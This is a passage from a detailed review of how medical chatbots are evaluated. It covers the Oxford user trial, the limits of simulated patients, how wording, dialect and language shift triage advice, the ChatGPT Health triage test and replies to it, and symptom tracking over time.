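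Some scenarios had very few questions, with ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage and six for tinnitus. Scores based on so few questions are noisy and would correlate poorly with almost anything, so the lack of correlation is less convincing than the size of the gap.

In the other test, GPT-4o played the participants. Its instructions, adapted from CRAFT-MD, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, consult one of the three models in short, plain messages, and then answer the same two questions. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each model, for 300 conversations.

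| | Model alone | Simulated patients using the model | People using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients did as well as the models working alone on disposition, but much worse on identifying conditions. Someone looking only at the averages might conclude that the simulation had captured more than half of the problem.

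For individual scenarios, however, simulated patients' accuracy did not predict people's accuracy well. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict people's accuracy on a scenario from simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that scenarios ten points easier for simulated patients were also ten points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated patients' accuracy did not help predict people's. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions and 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for disposition. None of the six intervals extended above 0.62.

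The disposition slopes probably make the simulation look a little worse than it is. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right disposition either all ten times or never. People's scores vary much less between scenarios, which lowers the slope even if the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The slopes for conditions are too close to zero for this to explain them.

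The all-or-nothing scores also suggest that GPT-4o simulated the patient in much the same way each of the ten times it was given a scenario, so the repetitions added little information. Ten people given the same scenario will leave out different things.

### What a score with simulated patients is worth

CRAFT-MD, AgentClinic, MedRoundsQA and KlinikeBench all use simulated patients, and their accuracy scores leave out what happens after the model gives its diagnosis. In the Oxford trial, the larger loss in performance came at that stage. KlinikeBench's 90.7% diagnostic accuracy, for instance, doesn't measure how many people would have understood the diagnosis or gone to the right place for care.

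Simulated patients also seem to be easier to question than real people. The best evidence comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, and rarely showed real uncertainty. When the customer-service program made a mistake, the models tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the program succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

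Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour and judgement into a score out of 100 for how closely a simulator resembles people. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o, which played the patients in the Oxford test, scored 71.2 overall but only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. Medicine may differ from flight bookings, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compared simulated users with about 1,000 real dialogues from 16 areas of chatbot use, also warns that simulations can make chatbots look too good.

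If a model can't reach the diagnosis when a simulated patient answers every question promptly and truthfully, it will probably struggle with a real person too. A high score is weaker evidence of how the model will do with real people, because part of it may be due to the simulated patient's cooperation. Simulated patients may also be good enough for comparing two models, which is what benchmarks are mostly used for. The Oxford results don't settle that, because they compare scenarios and include only three models.

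Developers are trying to make simulated patients less helpful. MedRoundsQA varies the patient's education and emotional state. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the medical facts fixed while changing the patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information, and it scores the simulation's realism separately from the chatbot's performance. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from a deliberately vague simulated patient with those from a standard one in 41 dialogues. They judged the vague patient more realistic in 46.3% of the dialogues and the standard one in 24.4%, with no clear difference in the rest.

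A simulated patient can seem realistic to a physician and still fail to predict what people do with a chatbot. Physicians know how patients talk to physicians, who ask questions and can see the patient. A better check is to run the same scenarios with people and with the simulation and compare the results, as Bean and colleagues did. Developers still use simulated users to test triage chatbots. *SIM-UT* (2026) covers three of these chatbots, including one for respiratory screening in India.

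### Objections to the Oxford trial

The participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented scenario. This could bias the results in either direction. A person in pain can say where it hurts and answer questions the scenario's writer didn't anticipate. They also have a much stronger reason to get the answer right than a participant paid £2.25. But a sick person may also be frightened or confused, and has no clearly written list of symptoms to copy. The control group also worked from invented scenarios, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute percentages.

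Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time the models were old. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the ChatGPT model used in the trial and that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions directly address the problem of incomplete first messages, but the figure comes from the company and has no baseline. If the older model asked a question in 2% of conversations, for example, a sixfold increase would still leave 88% without one.

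Better medical knowledge in newer models doesn't by itself remove the other sources of error. The three models in the trial already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested on their own, so better knowledge could add at most about five percentage points there. They had more room to improve on disposition (choosing the right level of care), but this may remain a weak point. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test with scripted prompts in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies.

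Another objection is that the control group could search the web, so the trial compared chatbots with the usual alternatives rather than with no help at all. That is arguably the right comparison for the UK, where nearly everyone can look at the NHS website, but it is less relevant to places without a free and trusted source in the local language. The comparison is also getting harder to repeat, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, which was still uncommon when the trial took place.

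Bean and colleagues conclude in their summary of the trial that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The results for naming conditions support this, but the trial found no significant difference between the chatbots and the usual sources for choosing the right care, which matters more to the patient's safety.

### Later trials and chatbots that ask first

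No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford measurements with newer models, so it is still unknown whether the gap has narrowed. At the end of November 2026, Flashman still described the Oxford study as the largest user study of chatbots giving medical advice to the public (*The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, 2026).

Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, has a record of a larger trial in China that had a target of 6,360 participants and ended in July 2025. Each person read one of 48 vignettes, guessed the diagnosis and the level of care, and then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Recording the first guess improves on the Oxford design because it shows how much each tool changed people's answers. The record includes no results.

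Two features of the Chinese trial make its results harder to interpret. The researchers registered it in November 2025, more than four months after it ended, whereas Bean and colleagues published their plan in advance. The Chinese trial also excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search users only if they finished in under three. DeepSeek may take longer to use, but the stricter limit could also leave that group with more careful participants.

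Other researchers have tested whether a chatbot does better when it asks questions before giving an answer. The largest such study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), ran in Google's Fitbit app and randomly assigned 13,917 people with symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as consumer chatbots normally do. The other four questioned the user over several messages, and three of these gave no diagnosis until the end.

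Diagnoses were more accurate when the chatbot led the conversation, by an average of 27.6%. Two versions followed the standard history-taking questions that medical students learn, and their first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases. The figure for the two versions that chose their own questions was 72.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that a chatbot that asks questions can improve on the usual kind of conversation without an especially clever way of choosing them.

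Those accuracy figures are based on only the 1,228 of 13,917 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Some of them had long-standing illnesses and may have known which symptoms to mention. Breda and colleagues also measured only whether the right condition was on the chatbot's list. The Oxford participants chose badly from an average of 2.21 suggestions, and choosing from a list of five could be harder. The study is therefore good evidence that a chatbot that asks questions before answering can get information users would otherwise leave out, but it doesn't show what users do with the reply.

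Flashman argues for teaching the public to use chatbots well and asks whether the NHS should help. Bean told the New York Times that the burden shouldn't necessarily fall on users, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Breda and colleagues' results support Bean's view, because their users gave more useful information without any training. Teaching might still help people judge a chatbot's answers.

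People seem willing to tolerate a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to discuss a health question of their own with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version trained to ask for context, in random order. Participants rated the questioning version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. It also had a different layout, with the best answer so far in a separate column, so the questions may not be the only reason for the higher ratings. Sayres and colleagues told participants not to act on what they read and didn't measure accuracy.

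Google has since tried a similar approach with people preparing for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 US adults, compared two structured chatbots with one that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better matched to the patient's situation, and rated all three chatbots similarly high on safety. People who used the structured chatbots were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before the appointment, so their answers can't show whether they went on to ask better questions or get better care.

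## How wording and context change the advice

Two participants in the Oxford trial got opposite advice from GPT-4o after describing the same headache in different words. A robustness test can show whether wording causes such differences. The researcher keeps the medical facts of a case fixed, changes something that shouldn't affect the advice, such as spelling or the patient's tone, and counts how often the advice changes.

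### Counting the changes

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the advice changes. Suppose two chatbots each advise 100 people either to stay at home or to go to hospital. Each case has a calm version and an anxious version with the same facts.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 80 | 65 |
| Right only in the calm version | 0 | 15 |
| Right only in the anxious version | 0 | 15 |
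| Wrong in both versions | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy in each version | 80% | 80% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 30% |

If b cases are right only in the calm version and c only in the anxious one, out of n cases, then

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

Chatbot B is equally accurate in both versions because the change in wording makes its advice wrong for 15 users and right for 15 others. For these 30 of its 100 users, getting the right advice depends on how they write.

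A model can also answer the same message differently each time, because its output is partly random. If it recommends hospital with probability p for a given case, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that is 18%, so randomness alone might explain an 18% flip rate between two wordings. Careful researchers therefore rerun the original message and compare the flip rate between identical runs with the flip rate between wordings.

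Some flips in the advice do little harm, such as a switch between an appointment tomorrow and a trip to the emergency department tonight when a doctor would accept either. A flip is harmful when the new advice is less urgent than is safe. Flips towards more urgent care mostly waste time and money. Flips that repeatedly give one group of patients less care are worse than the same number scattered at random.

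### Typos, tone and gender

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine kinds of change to about 200 written cases, mostly posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or "colourful" (more dramatic), added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case. GPT-4 and three smaller models answered each message. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, and having a test or referral.

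Changing how a message was written altered the advice about managing at home 5.4 to 12.9 percentage points more often than rerunning the original message did. Capital letters had the smallest effect and colourful language the largest.

The extra spaces raised the number of flips in advice about seeing a clinician by only 0.9 points over a rerun, but flips towards less care rose by 4.0 points. If both figures are shares of all cases, as the definitions imply, flips towards more care must have fallen by about 3 points. Overall accuracy didn't change, as with chatbot B, but wrong flips to managing at home became more common, rising by 5.9 points with colourful language. With the extra spaces, there were also about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

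A small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the tone and gender versions and also classified the replies. Its colourful messages were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and it may occasionally have altered a medical fact. These differences can't explain the effects of spaces and capital letters, which a simple program inserted.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models, again older ones, with ten doctors, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual doctors did (90.5%). That figure fell by 10.1 points when the tone became colourful. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original messages but never lost more than 3.6 points, so the model that is most accurate on the original messages isn't necessarily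 the one least affected by changes to them.

To check that the rewrites hadn't changed the medical content, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority decision was the same for both versions. Averaged over four kinds of change, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The doctors' scores hardly changed, largely because the researchers had selected cases where the majority decision stayed the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides better evidence that people are more consistent than models. Its human annotators' recommendations stayed mostly the same across changes of gender and style, while the models' recommendations shifted.

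Rewording pushed the advice towards less care in the 2025 MIT study but towards more unnecessary care in the 2026 one. The studies used different models and measures, so each result could be right for the models tested. Still, a developer can't assume that a badly worded message will produce overly cautious advice.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from real emergency department records. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and five models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. The rating changed within 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Ratings changed only about 0.4% of the time on retest, so chance explains few of these changes.

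Nemotron-3-Super changed its urgency rating most often, but almost evenly in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent than the man about 2.15 times as often as the reverse. A hospital that looked only at how often ratings changed could miss a consistent bias against women.

Hiding the name, age and gender cut Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%. Some drop is almost guaranteed, because the two versions are then nearly identical. The more useful finding is that the model's agreement with human triage ratings fell by only 2.3% in relative terms. Asking models to reason step by step raised the flip rate for four of the five.

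Newer models may be steadier, at least when the changes are small. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions that involve conflicting values. Paraphrasing a phrase in the case changed the models' decisions less than 9% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% rate when the same case was retested. Real patients' accounts differ by much more than a phrase, and when *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold whole cases as various patients might tell them, the models it tested became less accurate.

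### Dialect and language

Translating a message into another dialect without changing its meaning is harder than adding typos. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a language model to rewrite health questions in African American English. One result was "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." In that dialect, "done" usually marks something completed, so a reader could take the weight loss to be over. If a model gave less urgent advice in reply, it might have been responding to that change in meaning rather than to the dialect itself.

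*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on exam questions they had already answered correctly in standard American English. On one general set, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points when the same questions were asked in Singaporean or African American English. Because the models had answered every question correctly the first time, their scores could only fall, so part of that drop is ordinary retest noise. The questions weren't about patients and the models were mostly small, so this is weak evidence about medical advice today.

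Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a complaint of persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea in six languages, 30 times each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and in Arabic, and in none in Japanese or Hindi, although its severity scores ranged only from 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 across languages. With 30 runs per language, the underlying rate could be from 17% to 48% in English and as high as 11% in Japanese, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

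The model seems to have inferred the patient's location from the language of the message. When Wong added a sentence placing the patient in the United States, emergency recommendations for the other languages rose by up to 76.7 percentage points, to rates far above that for English with no location. Mentioning Tokyo in the English message lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%. Translating the Japanese message back into English gave about the same rate as the original English, so the translation into Japanese hadn't lost the symptoms.

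Some of this variation could be reasonable, because countries organise urgent care differently. It becomes harmful when the chatbot guesses the wrong country from the person's language, as it might for a Japanese speaker in Chicago. The chatbot could avoid this by asking where the person is. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other complaints.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

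OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes from 30 scenarios, presenting each scenario with and without objective findings such as blood tests. Three doctors set the correct urgency on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two adjacent levels.

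Each vignette came in 16 versions, which combined four two-way changes:

- The patient was Black or white.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
- The message did or didn't mention an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance.
- It did or didn't include an outside opinion on how serious the problem was, such as a friend saying "it's nothing serious".

This gave 960 responses, each in a new chat. Varying all four things together let the researchers estimate the effect of each from the same responses. But they ran each version only once, so they could not directly measure how much the responses would vary if the same version were repeated.

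ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours each time. Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other 5 were among 32 responses (16%) about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In an additional test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool made no such error in 128 responses. The 51.6% therefore mostly reflects one asthma case and can't be used as an estimate for emergencies in general.

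In the cases with two acceptable levels, the outside opinion clearly affected the recommendation, which shifted in 32 of 240 responses with an opinion (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Of the 32 shifts with an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. In cases with one correct level that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the supplementary tables show no sign that an opinion caused under-triage, which occurred in 15 of 112 responses with an opinion and 20 of 112 without. A friend or relative who plays down the symptoms can evidently change the recommendation in a close call, but this test doesn't show that such comments stop the tool from recognising an emergency.

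Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the estimates are imprecise. The under-triage rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher.

Adding information that should have been irrelevant had a more worrying effect. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history. When the message also included normal blood test results, the banner never appeared. Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safer, so this variation is harmful.

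### What the replies changed

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that people have conversations with ChatGPT Health rather than asking for one verdict from one prompt. A spokesperson also said that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk, Gizmodo reported. The test did rule out such questions, because its prompt required a single-letter answer even if the tool would normally ask something first. But Ramaswamy and colleagues regard their test as lenient, because real users leave out symptoms that the vignettes included.

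Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rates were:

| Message | Form of answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
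| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

The third and fourth rows use exactly the same message. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had been scored as "within 24 to 48 hours", though many told the person to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading. Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then had to reduce each of these plans to one letter.

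Requiring a model to answer with a letter can make it less likely to recommend emergency care. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, three models each chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they answered in prose.

The two teams also disagree about which answers should count as correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases the tool got wrong. The doctor who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. That scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so this disagreement affects the headline figure more than any statistical point does.

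I find the reply's criticism of the 51.6% figure convincing, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. Also, a conditional plan is safe only if the person checks the glucose reading and acts on it.

Later models still under-triage some respiratory problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

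### When the chatbot can ask

The ChatGPT Health test, the reply to it, *Sense and Sensitivity*, *EQUITRIAGE* and Wong's experiment all gave the model a single message. A follow-up question might have prevented many of the reversals in the advice. If a chatbot always asks how fast a headache came on, it matters less whether the first message was calm or dramatic.

The 2025 MIT study included a conversational test based on 1,333 vignettes from CRAFT-MD. Altering the vignettes lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the model read them directly and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient. These drops are practically equal, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation amplifies the problem. They suggest that asking questions didn't help these older models recover. Extra spaces in the vignette lowered accuracy by 9.1 points in conversation, which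 is odd because a simulated patient would presumably retell the case without them. The alterations may have affected the model playing the patient as well as the one making the diagnosis.

The language of a consultation can change which questions a model asks. In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models covered more of the recommended history in Korean. In English, they often kept asking about one symptom but diagnosed more accurately.

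*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest conversational triage test in this report. It tested a fixed version of the Personal Health Assistant from Verily, a health technology company, on 772 simulated patients. The assistant, built on GPT-5.4-mini, questioned each patient over several turns. It also received a medical history, which was probably fuller than many real users could supply.

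| | Errors | Rate (95% interval) | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases under-triaged | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6% to 9.8%) | 5% |
| Non-urgent cases told to use self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2% to 23.2%) | 15% |
| Cases over-triaged | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0% to 14.7%) | 30% |

To pass, the whole interval had to lie below the limit, so the assistant passed only on over-triage.

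Five doctors were assigned to judge each case's urgency without seeing the assistant's advice. The answer key used the level chosen by the majority or largest group, with most ties going to the more urgent level. Resolving those ties toward the less urgent level lowered urgent under-triage only to 5.6%, which still failed. The assistant under-triaged 3 of the 312 urgent cases on which all five doctors agreed and 25 of the other 94 (27%). A single doctor's answer key would have hidden this difference. Some of those 25 may be defensible judgements and others real misses.

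Doctors then reviewed the assistant's other advice in the 377 cases it hadn't sent for immediate care. They approved of its guidance on when to seek further help in 93.9% of ratings and of its suggested tests in 77.0%. These ratings are probably generous, because it is easier to agree with a sensible-looking answer than to reach it independently.

Patwardhan and colleagues' consistency checks covered only the doctors and the rules for combining their votes. They didn't rerun cases or have the same patient describe an illness in different ways, so how often the assistant's advice would change is unknown. MedRoundsQA found lower diagnostic accuracy with less educated simulated patients, which shows that such a comparison is possible in conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a simpler version for triage, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance. Two patients could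 then open with "my head is KILLING me" and "I have a headache", and give the same answer if the chatbot asks about the onset. If the advice still differed, the researchers could check whether the chatbot had asked only one of them or had asked both and treated the same answer differently.

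## Following symptoms over days and weeks

Most consultations tested so far take place in one sitting, but an illness can take days to become recognisable. A cough that is fading needs less attention than one that is getting worse, even if both sound the same today. To tell them apart, a chatbot needs a dated record of earlier reports.

### One stomach ache in four entries

An invented man of 24 writes to a chatbot four times about pain in his abdomen.

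| When he wrote | What he reported | Pain out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 pm | Dull ache around the navel, no appetite | 3 |
| Tuesday, 7 am | Same ache but stronger, vomited in the night | 5 |
| Tuesday, 6 pm | Pain now in the lower right, worse when walking, slight fever | 7 |
| Wednesday, 7 am | Sharp pain has eased, whole abdomen sore, high fever | 4 |

By Tuesday evening the symptoms closely match the typical pattern of appendicitis. The nerves of the appendix locate pain poorly, so the ache starts near the navel. It moves to the lower right when the inflammation reaches the lining of the abdominal wall, where people can feel pain precisely. Wednesday's entry is the most alarming, even though the pain score has dropped, because pain can ease for a while after an appendix bursts and infection then spreads through the abdomen.

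Abdominal pain, poor appetite, vomiting and fever, given as a single list, could fit either appendicitis or a stomach bug. The order in which they began helps separate the two, because pain usually comes before vomiting in appendicitis, while vomiting often comes first with a stomach bug. If pain came first in 90% of people with appendicitis and 45% of people with a stomach bug (both figures are invented), learning that pain came first would double the odds of appendicitis relative to a stomach bug. Four symptoms can begin in 24 orders, and a plain list doesn't show which one occurred.

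The list also leaves out the trend. The man's pain rose from 3 to 7 in 22 hours and then fell to 4. A system that kept only the latest score would have a number close to Monday's, and one that compared that score with Tuesday's might tell him he was getting better.

A more useful record would store each observation with several labels:

entry = (symptom, place, severity, time it happened, time he reported it, current or past)

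Besides filling in those labels, the system has to detect when he stops writing, call in a person when the record suggests he is in danger, and tell him in advance which changes mean he should stop typing and get help.

### Picking symptoms out of ordinary sentences

Researchers usually score symptom capture with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's recorded symptoms that are correct, and recall is the share of the symptoms in the text that the model recorded.

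F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect record and falls sharply if either measure is low.

In *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026) cut 264 simulated doctor–patient interviews into 3,085 short excerpts. Two people independently marked which of 16 symptoms each excerpt mentioned, and a third settled disagreements. Nine models then did the same task. Their F1 scores on the three most common symptoms ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the best model overall:

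| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Cough | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

When GPT-4.1 recorded pain it was usually right, but it missed 38% of the excerpts that mentioned pain. Nearly all the models made more misses than false alarms on these symptoms. This may not matter much in a single interview, because pain came up in an average of 3.7 excerpts per interview and a model could catch a later mention. In a diary, one missed message can remove the decisive fact, such as the Tuesday evening entry that is the only record that the man's pain moved.

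F1 can also overstate a model's ability. On the simpler question of whether an excerpt mentioned any symptom, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.82. But 68% of the excerpts did, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 0.81.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts were basic. Davis and colleagues attribute some errors to a lack of guidance on borderline cases, such as whether bringing up sputum counts as a cough. Clearer instructions and newer models would probably raise the scores.

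McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) had already reported higher scores in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, a study of 11 respiratory symptoms in emergency department notes. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 91.4% on 202 notes from Boston Children's Hospital and 94.0% on 308 notes from 21 departments in Indiana. The diagnostic codes hospitals attach to a visit scored only 45.1% and 26.9%, so the model recovered a lot of information that the codes leave out.

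These notes were an easier source than a patient's own messages, because a doctor had already put the patient's account into medical language. The researchers also used older software to find notes with enough examples of each symptom, which may have favoured symptoms described in standard terms. Neither study scored dates or severity, so a model could do well on both and still produce a useless timeline.

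### Dates and a scale that stays put

If a patient writes on Wednesday that the pain "started on Monday night", a system that records Wednesday as the onset makes the illness look a day and a half shorter than it is. *PIA* (2026) describes a memory system for a consumer health chatbot that stores when something happened separately from when the user mentioned it. The system also keeps the user's original words, so someone can check a doubtful date.

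*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) converts phrases such as "for the past week" into timestamps and tags each symptom with the most recent one. This is meant to help separate new complaints from long-standing ones, but a tracker also needs the date each symptom began. With only the latest tag, the man's record on Wednesday would show abdominal pain that day but not when it started.

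Their system also turns words such as "mild" and "severe" into numerical weights. The formula makes the weights of all the symptoms in a note add up to one, which is a problem if they are used to follow a patient over time. Two equally weighted symptoms get 0.5 each. If two more equally weighted symptoms appear the next day, all four get 0.25, and the first two seem to have halved in severity although they haven't changed. Fan and colleagues designed the weights for ranking diagnoses from one note, where this matters less. Their experiments scored the final diagnoses, so the results don't show how often the dates or weights were right.

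If a chatbot asks "how are you coping?" one day and "how bad is the pain?" the next, a change in the answer could come from the change in the question. Cancer researchers avoid this problem by asking the same questions every time. Their standard questionnaire, PRO-CTCAE, can ask separately how often a symptom occurs, how bad it is and how much it interferes with daily life. In the trial data behind *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening on the patient-reported outcomes*, patients answered 11 such questions about seven symptoms each week, including all three kinds for pain but only severity for constipation. A chatbot could let people talk freely and then ask fixed questions like these.

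### Keeping old facts without mistaking them for new ones

By Wednesday the man's pain is no longer around his navel, but its earlier location is still one of the most useful facts about him. If the system overwrites that location, it loses the movement of the pain. If it keeps the location without marking it as past, it could treat it as current. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) gives a similar example in which a patient's fasting blood glucose rises from 7.2 to 9.8 mmol/L within days. The latest value is high, but the system can detect the rise only if it keeps both values.

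Developers also want to remove unimportant details from memory, but it is hard to know in advance which details will prove unimportant. The filter in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) deleted a note about short-term throat dryness and kept persistent exercise intolerance. The deletions did no visible harm on MedMemoryBench, where the pooled score rose slightly from 39.11 to 40.32. But many illnesses begin with a complaint that looks minor and temporary, and the dull ache and missed dinner on Monday evening might well have been deleted.

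Several tests from 2026 measure this kind of memory. *MemTrace* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, tests whether a system knows what is true now, what was true before, and how it changed. A system that knows only what is true now would fail as a symptom diary. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) turns hospital records into dialogues for 100 patients, with about 30 sessions each. Models were consistently worse at connecting facts from different hospital admissions than at using facts from one admission, even when they could take in very long texts or search an external memory.

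Finding one fact among many in a patient's record is also a problem. *MedCache* (2026) includes a benchmark in which the average patient has 2,125 laboratory measurements, many of them out of date. Of the benchmark's 188 questions, 46 require the model to combine information from different times.

In *MedMT-Bench*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 400 long medical conversations, averaging 22 rounds, and the best model scored 59.75%. The test also covers safety and resistance to distraction, so the score doesn't measure memory alone.

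The benchmark in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) is the closest match to a daily diary. It simulates 20 users for 90 days each and scores whether a system relies on outdated values, corrects misreported numbers and responds to critical readings. Unlike real users, the simulated users check in every day.

### Silence and alarms

If the man sends no report on Thursday, he could be better or in surgery. A symptom tracker needs a rule for missed reports, and the safest is probably to have someone check on him. In PRO-TECT, a large US trial of weekly symptom surveys for people with cancer, staff phoned patients within 72 hours of a missed survey, according to Oncology Nursing News' *PRO-TECT Trial Shows That ePROs May Be Feasibly Implemented Into Routine Oncology*. Patients completed 91.5% of the surveys.

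Automated calls may not be enough to fill gaps in symptom follow-up. In the randomised trial *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, only 2,720 of 5,498 AI voice calls (49.5%) connected. If a system treated unanswered calls as a sign of good health, it would have no evidence for that conclusion after about half the calls.

The next decision is when a report should trigger an alert. *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, by Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026), gives unusually detailed figures. In this German trial, PRO B, patients filled in a weekly questionnaire on their phones. If their answers were clearly worse than before, the system emailed a nurse or doctor, who was supposed to phone them within 48 hours.

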